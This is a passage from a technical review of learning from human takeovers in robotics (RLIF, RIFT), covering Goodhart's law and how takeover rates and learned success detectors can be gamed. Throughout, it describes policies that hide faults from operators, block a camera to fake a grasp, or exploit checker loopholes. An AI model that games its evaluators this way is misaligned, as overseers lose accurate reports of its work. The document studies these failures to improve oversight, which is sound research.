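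California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has replaced its requirement that companies report disengagements. The reason given in California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* was that stakeholders wanted to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety, not that companies had gamed the number. The new metrics, listed in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, include system failures, hard braking and vehicle immobilizations. Counting immobilizations can catch a car that stops and stays stopped, which a count of takeovers may miss.

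These failures differ in how much damage they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Picking the luckiest of ten equal policies is an example of the weak form, and replacing the careful policy with the one that has hard-to-see faults is an example of the strong one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the form depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare.

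### When a proxy reverses a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy could go wrong. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. The proxy then prefers the policy that is actually worse. The careful policy and the one with hard-to-see faults are such a pair.

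Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never scores a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

A proxy can also fail by ignoring how much each item matters. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that gives each room 1 point scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than both together. A fixed penalty per takeover has the same flaw, because it penalizes two takeovers for crooked glasses more than one for a broken glass.

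Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are very hard to rule out. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy, as the set of all possible policies does. Unless the proxy or the true reward rates every policy in the set equally, the proxy avoids reversals only if it ranks the whole set exactly as the true reward does. The theorem covers takeovers because a penalty of φ(s,a) for each action is a reward function.

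This standard is too strict to separate good operators from bad ones. If an operator stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all takeovers, so the takeover signal is close to ideal. The signal is still almost certainly hackable, because it penalizes trivial and disastrous departures equally and so ranks some imperfect policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

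The result is milder for a team that chooses among a few finished policies. In that case, some useful proxy without reversals always exists, provided the policies meet a minor technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. However, the takeover rate may not be such a proxy.

### Three ways the takeover rate can fail

The takeover rate can fail to distinguish a policy that racks every glass perfectly from one that never moves. Pronovost and colleagues measure this problem as the largest difference in true return between any two policies that minimize takeovers. The difference is zero if the operator stops every action except the best one, but it can be very large if the operator stops only one bad action in one state. In their lunar lander simulation, for example, descending too fast near the ground triggered a takeover, and one policy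 avoided this by staying away from the ground.

The two policies tie only if the working one makes no mistakes that the operator stops. Robots that attempt a task are rarely perfect, and one such mistake gives the working policy a higher takeover rate than the policy that never moves.

The takeover rate can also rank finished policies wrongly, even if nobody trained them to avoid takeovers. Suppose a company buys two policies and deploys the one with fewer takeovers. It will choose the policy with hard-to-stop faults, which has a takeover rate of 4.9%, over the careful policy, which has a rate of 7.3%, and will end up with three times as many faults as the careful policy would have produced.

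Training can make behavior worse by rewarding faults that operators miss. Suppose a policy starts with visible faults in 20% of episodes and hidden faults in another 10%. Operators notice the visible faults with probability 0.9 and the hidden ones with probability 0.1. The other factors are 0.9, as before. The takeover rate is 14.6% + 0.8%, or 15.4%. If training removes the visible faults, the rate drops to 0.8%. If training instead turns the visible faults into hidden ones, for example by having the arm scrape glasses on the side the operator can't see, the rate drops to 2.4%.

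The reward for hiding the visible faults is therefore almost 90% of the reward for fixing them. Which change the robot learns may depend mostly on which is easier to find. Even if it fixes the visible faults, takeovers fall by 95% and faults by only two thirds, so the takeover rate makes the progress look greater than it is.

### Why the robot does not have to intend anything

All of these failures can happen without any intent to deceive. A learning algorithm tries variations of a policy and makes the ones with higher reward more likely. If scrapes on the far side of a glass bring fewer penalties than scrapes on the near side, the policy will shift toward scraping the far side, even if it has no representation of the operator.

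Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to position itself between the object and the camera, which earned it an undeserved high score from the learned model evaluating it. Rewarding whatever scored well is enough to produce such behavior, even though it looks like a trick. Choosing among finished policies by takeover rate can favor similar behavior even if the policies learned nothing from takeovers.

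*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" for cases in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, and describes the language models it studied as too weak to be expected to do this. A policy that has only drifted toward hidden faults will probably repeat the ones that training rewarded, while a policy that could model the operator might find new ways to avoid a takeover in unfamiliar situations. The takeover rate can mislead in both cases, so showing that a robot has no intentions does not show that its low takeover rate reflects good behavior.

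### Whether an attentive operator solves the problem

Defenders of these methods can reply that the example assumes an inattentive operator. An attentive one would see the scrapes and would step in when the robot stood idle, so the robot could avoid takeovers only by behaving well.

People seem to react to idleness. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of the operator in which a takeover becomes likely when the robot's prospects of success have not improved by some minimum amount over the last k steps. They used it to rank six learning algorithms by final success, and the ranking was identical to the one from real operators. Such an operator would soon take over from a robot that stands still, unless their instructions forbade it, but might not react to an arm that scratches each glass while moving steadily toward the slot, because the arm still appears to be making progress.

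Attention also limits how badly the takeover rate can mislead. Let c be the product of the last three factors, which is the chance that a fault leads to a takeover. If takeovers follow only faults, the takeover rate is the fault rate f times c. A policy B with more faults than a policy A then looks better only if

f_B / f_A < c_A / c_B.

In the example, c is 0.729 for the careful policy and 0.081 for the one with hard-to-see faults, a ratio of 9. The second policy could therefore have almost nine times as many faults as the careful one and still have a lower takeover rate. If the operator is attentive enough that c always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the ratio is at most 1.5. The takeover rate could then misrank two policies with similar numbers of faults, but a policy with twice as many faults as another would always have the higher rate.

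The formula also shows that consistency matters more than attention. An operator who stops only 20% of faults, but stops every kind equally often, produces a takeover rate of 2% for the careful policy and 6% for a policy with three times as many faults. These rates rank the two policies correctly, even though most faults go uncorrected. An operator who catches nearly all of one kind of fault and almost none of another can produce a wrong ranking despite watching closely.

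The objection therefore succeeds only if c is similar for every kind of fault the robot might commit, including failure to do the task. Takeovers without a fault must also be rare, or at least equally common for every policy. If some faults are much worse than others, the penalties must reflect that.

These conditions must also hold for the faults the robot has after training, which may differ from the ones it started with. Suppose the company tests the operator at the start on visible faults and finds that 73% lead to a takeover. If training then turns those faults into hidden ones, only 8% will lead to a takeover, even though the operator watches as closely as before.

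## Policies that avoid takeovers without doing the task

A robot can have many ways to avoid takeovers even when its operator never misses the fault they are watching for. Pronovost and colleagues, who introduced the takeover rule φ(s,a), determine which policies remain available to the robot under such an operator, and what a learning algorithm does when several of them lead to equally few takeovers.

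### Policies as points in a polytope

Their analysis describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is the policy's occupancy measure,

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t. Early steps count for more because of the discount factor γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions.

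Suppose an arm holds a glass above the rack. At each step it can wait, lower the glass into its slot, or lower it onto the edge of the rack, where it breaks. After lowering the glass, it has no more choices to make. With γ = 0.9, the three simplest policies have these occupancy measures:

| Policy | Waiting | Lowering into slot | Lowering onto edge | Glass in slot | Glass broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
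| Always waits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers into the slot at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lowers onto the edge at once | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Every other policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of these rows. If the robot flips a coin at each step to decide whether to wait or lower the glass into the slot, its occupancy measure is about 9% of the first row and 91% of the second, since a robot that waits soon gets another chance to lower the glass. The three rows are therefore the corners of a triangle, and each policy corresponds to a point in it.

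*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains that the same holds for larger tasks. The occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the polytope has up to 300 dimensions. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a there, so the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy visits.

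The expected takeover rate, as a discounted share of time steps, is then

takeover rate = Σ φ(s,a) μ(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives the same formula for the expected return under any reward. It is linear in μ, so a point halfway between two policies has a takeover rate halfway between theirs. (The formula counts how often the robot does things the operator would stop, and leaves out where the robot ends up after a takeover.)

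If the operator stops the arm only when it lowers a glass onto the edge, the takeover rates at the three corners are 0 for waiting forever, 0 for placing the glass and 0.1 for lowering it onto the edge. The rate is also 0 at every point on the side of the triangle between the first two corners. The points that minimize a linear function on a polytope always form a set of this kind, called a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side or the whole polytope.

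When at least one policy avoids all takeovers, the face consists of every policy with μ(s,a) = 0 wherever φ(s,a) > 0, meaning every policy that never does anything the operator might stop.

### How much a takeover rule leaves open

The fewer actions the operator objects to, the more policies avoid all takeovers. Suppose a task has 100 states and 4 actions, with a single best action in each state. If the operator stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all takeovers. If the operator stops only one bad action in one state, at least three quarters of the deterministic policies avoid takeovers, or about 10⁶⁰ policies. Every mixture of these policies also avoids takeovers.

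The gap in true return that Pronovost and colleagues define also measures how informative a rule is:

gap(φ) = max [J(π) − J(π′)], over all policies π and π′ with the fewest takeovers.

A smaller gap means a more informative rule. If placing the glass is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, the operator who stops only the collision leaves a gap of 1, the largest possible in this task. If the operator also stops the arm when it waits, only the policy that places the glass avoids takeovers, so the gap is 0.

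The gap can be 0 even when several policies remain. For example, a policy that approaches the slot from the left and one that approaches from the right can both remain if they do the job equally well. The gap can also be 0 under a useless takeover rule. If an operator stopped every attempt to lower a glass, only the policy that waits forever would remain. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the expert's own policy never triggers a takeover.

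A lenient takeover rule can fail to lead training to a good corner of the polytope even when that corner is among the rule's minima, because bad corners score just as well. Karwowski and colleagues study a different problem. They generated small simulated environments with random true rewards and trained policies on proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as optimization of the proxy continued. They attribute the fall to sufficiently inaccurate proxies having their maximum at a different corner from the true reward.

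### What RLIF chooses when policies tie

RLIF's only reward is the penalty for takeovers, so every policy that avoids all takeovers earns the same return, 0. Something else in the algorithm has to determine which of these policies the robot learns.

According to *RLIF*, its learning algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, a method that pays the robot a bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages it to explore. The full objective is to maximize the expected value of

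Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αHₜ),

where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's choice at step t and α sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is zero when the robot always takes the same action and highest when all its actions are equally likely. Within the face, r is 0, so only the entropy term remains. Pronovost and colleagues conclude that RLIF then amounts to maximum-entropy learning with zero reward. It looks for the most random behavior that the operator won't stop.

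In the glass example, this favors waiting. Once the glass is in its slot, the arm has no choices left and collects no more entropy, but if it waits, it can collect more at the next step. For γ = 0.9 and a small α, the best policy under this objective has an 84% chance of waiting at each step and a 16% chance of lowering the glass into the slot. If the arm has two harmless ways to wait, such as drifting left or right, the chance of lowering the glass falls to about 0.1% per step, and a real arm always has far more than two.

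### A lander that avoids the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation, using Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, and Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. In Lunar Lander, a craft must fire its engines to land softly between two flags, and an episode counts as a success if it earns at least 200 points.

For each task, they first trained an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They then used behavioral cloning on the expert's demonstrations to produce prior policies of varying skill. The learning robot practiced under a simulated operator, which used the expert as the standard for takeovers and could stop the robot but never steered it. They measured success with the operator absent, and the takeover rate as the share of episodes in which the operator stepped in at least once.

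Their baseline was RLIF without the operator's corrections. It started from the prior policy, but its objective did not keep it close to that policy. The Berkeley group's version also had expert trajectories and the operator's steering in its buffer. The baseline's failures therefore show what a policy learns from takeovers alone, and full RLIF could do better under the same takeover rule.

The clearest failures came from simple, hand-written rules. Pronovost and colleagues plotted the expert's landings, marked regions of speed and position that the expert never entered, and had the operator stop the lander whenever it entered one. One rule concerned vertical speed near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by keeping the lander away from the ground. An expert landing and an endless flight both had a takeover rate of zero under these rules, so the outcome fits the analysis of the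 face.

Different runs of RLIF with the same vertical-speed rule also produced visibly different policies. One would expect this if the takeover signal does not fully specify the task, because chance events early in training can then determine which of the equally rewarded policies the robot learns. On Half Cheetah, where the robot has to run forward, RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by bouncing.

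Most of the other experiments used the Berkeley group's value-based takeover rule, with the expert's own values as the reference and no random errors. On Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues set the operator's tolerance, B, to 5, 3 and 1 for weakly, moderately and highly informative takeovers.

Such a rule can miss a lander that never lands, because it is applied to one action at a time and one step of delay loses few points. Suppose the rest of a flight is worth 200 points to the expert. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, hovering for one step and then landing perfectly is worth about 198, ignoring the little fuel used. The gap of 2 is too small for an operator with B = 5 or B = 3 to act on. It is just as small at the next step, so those operators would let the lander hover indefinitely. An operator with B = 1 would step in immediately.

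The people Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded would probably be less patient with a hovering lander, unless they had instructions like those in the WHIRL experiments.

### Keeping the robot close to its prior policy

If takeovers can't say what the task is, that information has to come from somewhere else. Pronovost and colleagues take it from the prior policy. A policy trained on demonstrations may make many mistakes, but it usually tries to do the task. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalizes takeovers and also penalizes departures from the prior policy. It maximizes

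E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ,aₜ))] − ω E[Σ γᵗ KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))],

where π₀ is the prior policy and ω sets the strength of the second penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when the new policy chooses its actions exactly as the prior policy does, and grows when the new policy often takes actions that the prior policy rarely takes.

Pronovost and colleagues show that this is the same as maximum-entropy learning with a reward of −φ(s,a) + ω log π₀(a|s). Within the face, φ is still 0, but the reward is no longer 0 because it is higher for actions the prior policy favored.

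Suppose the prior policy in the glass example has a 60% chance of lowering the glass into the slot, a 30% chance of waiting, and a 10% chance of hitting the edge. The operator stops only the collisions. With a small ω, a policy trained with RIFT almost never hits the edge. At each step it has a 70% chance of lowering the glass into the slot and a 30% chance of waiting, which is close to the prior policy's balance between the two. With the same takeovers, RLIF produced a policy that waited 84% of the time.

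RIFT finds this policy with residual Q-learning, which adds a new goal to an existing policy. As *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) explains, the method assumes that the prior policy is the best maximum-entropy policy for some unknown reward r, and it seeks the best policy for ωr + r_R, where r_R is the added reward. It estimates only the difference between the values under the combined reward and ω times the values under r. From the prior policy, it needs only the action probabilities, so it works with policies that were trained only to imitate demonstrations. In RIFT, the added reward is −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise.

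The experiments used a simplified version of the penalty, equal to about 0.2 times the squared distance between the robot's action and the prior policy's usual action. If one engine setting differs from the prior policy's by 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for a takeover. Pronovost and colleagues needed this simplification because training with the prior policy's exact probabilities was unstable. On Half Cheetah, performance collapsed even when they removed the takeover penalty and the robot only had to keep behaving as before.

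RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF under all three Lunar Lander rules, and the advantage was largest when takeovers were least informative. Part of that pattern comes from the design, since Pronovost and colleagues chose the values of B based on RLIF's performance. The comparison with the prior policy is stronger evidence that combining the two sources of information helps. On Half Cheetah, RIFT earned more reward than either the prior policy or RLIF.

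The best value of ω rose as takeovers became less informative, so a robot with a lenient operator should stay closer to its prior policy. On Half Cheetah, 0.001 worked best with the stricter operator and 0.01 with the more lenient one. Values within a factor of 10 of the best one performed nearly as well.

Under the hand-written rules, RIFT avoided takeovers and also flew to the landing area. It learned to land even when the forbidden range of vertical speeds overlapped partly or fully with the expert's own speeds, which breaks the theory's assumption that the expert never triggers a takeover. RIFT responded by descending more slowly than the expert or the prior policy. In some episodes it missed the landing area, circled back and tried again, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

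### When takeovers move a policy toward the expert's

Pronovost and colleagues also give a condition under which adding a small takeover penalty brings a policy closer to the expert's:

Σ φ(s,a) μ_robot(s,a) > Σ φ(s,a) μ_expert(s,a).

The left side is the robot's takeover rate, and the right side is the rate the expert would have under the same operator. The penalty therefore helps as long as the operator stops the robot more often than they would stop the expert. The condition holds by a wide margin if, for example, the rates are 15% and 1% of time steps. An operator who reacts only to bad situations can still provide a useful signal, because the condition does not require them to judge individual actions.

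"Closer" here refers to the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the expert visits. The result follows from the slope of that divergence at the current policy, so it applies only to a small update. Pronovost and colleagues stress that it does not show that RIFT will reach the expert's policy in general.

The condition also shows why takeovers don't help a robot that has stopped doing the task. A lander that never approaches the ground has a takeover rate of 0, so the left side cannot exceed the right, and more supervision by the same operator would not get it to try landing again.

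### Late, missed and mistaken takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues then made their simulated operators less reliable. In one test the operator reacted late, and in others it randomly failed to step in when it had a reason to, or stepped in when it had none. The table shows the share of successful episodes after training.

| Operator | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
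| No random errors | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of steps that call for a takeover | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 95% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Misses 99% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Mistaken takeover in 60% of episodes | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Mistaken takeover in 90% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Mistaken takeover in 99% | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF failed when interventions were delayed. If the operator reacts 32 steps late, the full penalty goes to an action that may have been harmless. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action that caused the problem still receives about 72% of the penalty, but every action in between receives more. This can teach the robot to avoid whatever tends to come before a late intervention. RIFT probably coped with the delay because its prior policy already favored sensible actions in those states, though the test does not isolate the reason.

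Random misses did little harm to RIFT. If the operator misses a fraction p of the steps that call for a takeover, the average penalty for every fault shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p). Even with a miss rate of 99% per step, the probability that the operator reacts at least once to a fault that lasts 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But if the operator always misses the same kind of fault, φ is 0 for that fault and policies that commit it join the face.

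Mistaken takeovers did more damage because each one stops the recording, and the robot learns nothing about what would have come next. Even a 0.8% chance of a mistaken takeover at each step means that the operator wrongly stops about 90% of 300-step episodes. RIFT still succeeded 91% of the time at that level. Its advantage over RLIF disappeared when 99% of episodes were wrongly stopped, where their average success rates differed by 0.02 and both varied widely between runs. RLIF's results generally rise and fall without a clear pattern as errors become more common, so small differences between its results at different error rates mean little.

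### What the prior policy has to contribute

RIFT depends on a prior policy that contains information the takeovers lack. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch on the takeover reward alone. It succeeded in about half of its episodes, roughly as often as a prior policy trained on demonstrations. But RIFT did not meaningfully outperform RLIF when it started from this policy, whereas starting from the demonstration-based one had led to a large improvement. A prior policy's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will help.

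RIFT did worse than RLIF when its prior policy was randomly initialized, because it penalized departures from meaningless behavior. It also failed when the penalty was too strong. At ω = 100, 100,000 times the usual value, the policy stayed close to the prior policy and did not improve.

A fault can also survive if neither the operator's interventions nor the prior policy corrects it. When the operator stopped the lander only for horizontal errors, RIFT flew to the landing area but sometimes crashed into the ground. Similarly, if a robot arm's demonstrator often scraped glasses on the side facing away from the operator, the operator would not stop the scrapes, and the penalty for departing from the prior policy would discourage the robot from avoiding them.

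All the operators in these experiments were simulated, either by comparing values with a trained expert or by checking hand-written limits. The value-based operator had the same tolerance in every state, but Pronovost and colleagues point out that a person might be very strict when a crash is possible and relaxed otherwise. The size of the gap that real operators leave is unknown. Measuring it directly would require knowing the true return of every policy that a given person would leave alone, including policies no robot has tried.

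## Faults that operators do not notice

Suppose the arm now carries full glasses to a table. Sometimes it tilts a glass and spills water, and sometimes it sets a glass down so hard that a hairline crack forms. The operator sees the spill but rarely notices the crack. The crack is an unnoticed fault, one that the operator would have taken over to prevent if they had perceived it in time. A tolerated fault is one the operator sees but allows, such as a glass placed slightly off center.

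Neither kind of fault appears in the takeover record, but they need different remedies. If the company tells its operators to be stricter, they will take over more often for off-center glasses but not for cracks, because they already object to cracks. To tell the two kinds apart, the company could show an operator a close-up recording afterward and ask whether they would have stepped in.

A tired operator can miss any fault, whereas a blocked camera view tends to hide the same one every time.

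### When misses change what the robot learns

Let nₖ be the average number of faults of kind k per episode, and mₖ the share of them that the operator misses. With a penalty of 1 per takeover, a policy's expected penalty per episode is

Σ nₖ(1 − mₖ), summed over all kinds of fault.

If the operator misses every kind of fault equally often, the factor 1 − m is the same for all of them. The penalties shrink, but a policy with more faults still receives a larger total penalty, as with the operator described earlier who stopped only 20% of each kind.

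If the operator misses 10% of spills and 95% of cracks, each spill adds 0.9 to the robot's penalty on average, and each crack adds 0.05. A policy that prevents one spill but causes ten cracks lowers its average penalty from 0.9 to 0.5. Even with 17 cracks, the penalty would be lower, at 0.85. More training does not correct this, because extra data only lets the algorithm estimate the wrong penalties more precisely.

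Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language models trained with automatic checkers, give a formula that covers false alarms as well as misses. Applied to an operator who misses a share m of faulty actions and stops a share f of faultless ones, it becomes

P(takeover) = f + (1 − m − f)F,

where F is 1 for a faulty action and 0 for a faultless one. With m = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the operator stops 40% of faulty actions and 10% of faultless ones. The difference of 0.3 still points the robot in the right direction, though it will learn more slowly. The signal disappears when m + f reaches 1 and reverses beyond that. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether there is a fault, not on which fault it is. It also fits a checker that gives one verdict per answer better than an operator who watches continuously, since a slow, careful robot gives the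 operator more time to take over by mistake.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and built errors into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. In another version, the program also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and learning stalled.

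The worst result came from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write text resembling computer code and then make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can occur even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training. An operator's average miss rate, measured before training, could be an equally poor predictor of collapse.

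### An Atari agent and a grasping hand

The best-known examples of learning systems exploiting gaps in human supervision date from 2017. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours.

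In Pong and Space Invaders, the catastrophes were easy to recognize, and the classifier blocked all of them. The Pong classifier still worked against an agent that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which could happen in more varied ways. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent reached a kind of situation that the classifier failed to recognize as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

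Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the classifier's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the classifier's gaps came at least partly from labeling errors. The agent also had an incentive to find those gaps, because the game's scoring happened to reward some deaths. A robot has a similar incentive if a careless motion earns its task reward sooner.

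Rare faults are especially hard to teach to a classifier. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and one observation in 166 showed a catastrophe. The classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which took about 4.4 hours to collect. If only one observation in 100,000 had shown a catastrophe, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

A classifier that does well in a test may still work poorly during training. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used classifiers to block dangerous actions in a small grid world where the agent had to stay out of the water. A classifier trained on 1,000 steps of supervision caught 96% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test. During training, however, the agent entered the water 157 times with a classifier and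 188 times without one. They do not report that the agent exploited the classifier. The agent may simply have visited states unlike those in the test.

The other case from 2017 used human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and the policy learned to maximize the predicted reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that this method produced the camera-blocking robot mentioned earlier, a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to people seeing the scene from only one viewpoint. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

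The method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person's answer was random. This is a reasonable correction for occasional slips, but it cannot correct for a camera angle that misleads everyone in the same way.

### Robots that exploit success detectors

Robotics researchers often replace the human judge with a success detector, a program that uses camera images to determine whether the robot has done its task. Policies can exploit these too. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can reach states that are unlike the detector's training examples and that the detector wrongly classifies as successes. Its remedy is to have a person label a modest number of states during training. *SERL* (2024) describes another remedy, adding every state the policy visits to the detector's training set as an example of failure.

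Many newer detectors are vision-language models, which take in images and text and can therefore assess a video against a written instruction, though not always accurately. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on an assembly task using only such a model's assessments as rewards. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

A low success rate would alert engineers, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a fault that grew while success was also rising. The researchers trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of several with a robot arm. Some policies learned from the verdicts of Robometer, a vision-language judge, and others from the simulator's record of whether the correct drawer was open. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. Each row of the table shows the results of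 120 trials.

| Reward in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's record (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). An engineer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. For the last row, Luo and colleagues redrew each simulated attempt with the other drawers in their starting positions before Robometer scored it. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress, and most of the increase disappeared.

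Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On the starting policy's attempts in simulation, it gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most of them achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximizes a score r while penalizing distance from the starting policy π₀ with weight β. The best policy under this objective chooses each course of action τ with probability

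π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. A fault can therefore spread even if it scores no better than success, as long as it scores better than what the robot usually does. In a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. In the arrangement they picked, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell to zero.

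The same reasoning applies to takeovers, because RIFT's objective has this form if the robot makes a single choice per episode, with −φ as the score and ω in place of β. Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's episodes are faultless, 60% contain a spill and 20% contain a crack, with the same miss rates as before. Training with β = 0.5 raises the share of faultless episodes to about 42% and cuts the share with spills to about 21%, but it nearly doubles the share with cracks, to about 38%. The takeover rate still falls from 55% to 20% of episodes.

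Luo and colleagues trained in simulation, where attempts are easy to run. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares its judge with a rival, RoboReward, in training on a real arm. One task was to put a bowl on a table. During training, RoboReward produced 6 correct reports of success and 45 false ones, often because the arm had handled some other object. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, but it reached 85% with Robometer.

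RoboReward's errors did more damage when the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often accepted this as success, so it rewarded the robot for repeating an existing fault, not for discovering a trick. After training, the arm still often dropped the corn into the surrounding dish rack, and its success rate remained at 20%, compared with 70% under Robometer.

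Developers have a stake in the results of such comparisons. The survey *No Free Checker* points out that claims about a judge's resistance to exploitation usually come from the people who built it, and that robotics has barely studied how far one can optimize a policy against a learned judge. An imperfect judge can still be useful. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report that training with their judge raised success on two real tasks from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%, over 20 trials each. Rewards from a person worked even better.

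### Whether the same would happen with a live operator

None of these cases involves a robot that learned to commit faults because a live operator missed them, and no published example of that is known. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the takeover record doesn't include faults that the operator missed. A team would find them only by inspecting the robot's work another way.

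An operator who becomes suspicious can also do things that a fixed detector cannot, such as walking around the robot, looking more closely and stopping behavior they used to let pass. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a person could intervene while a real arm learned from the verdicts of a detector, RoboReward. The detector had trouble telling near-successes from successes, and the policy did not improve reliably. The person kept intervening frequently, so the takeover rate revealed a problem that the detector had missed. But the reward came from the detector, so the policy was not directly rewarded for looking good to the person.

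Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human judgments throughout training kept policies from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A live operator provides new judgments automatically, because they always watch the latest policy, but this helps only with faults they can see. The simulated hand fooled people who were judging its behavior directly. An operator sees more than a two-second clip but has less time to decide. People comparing clips typically took three to five seconds per answer, and in that time a robot may have set down the glass and moved on.

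Real robots also train on far less data than simulated ones. In the Road Runner experiment, the agent found the gap after 16 million frames, and Luo and colleagues used 5,040 episodes in each of their main training runs. The Berkeley group's peg experiment lasted 20 minutes, enough for at most 240 five-second episodes. A robot that encounters a hidden fault on average once in 10,000 episodes has about a 2% chance of encountering it in 240.

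But if the prior policy already cracks a glass in 5% of episodes, about 12 cracks will occur in those 240 episodes. If operators miss 95% of cracks, there is a better than even chance that none of the 12 leads to a takeover, whereas 12 spills would lead to about 11 takeovers. The algorithm could learn from that difference quickly. The corn task, whose training run lasted only about 40 minutes, shows that a short run offers little protection against faults of this kind.

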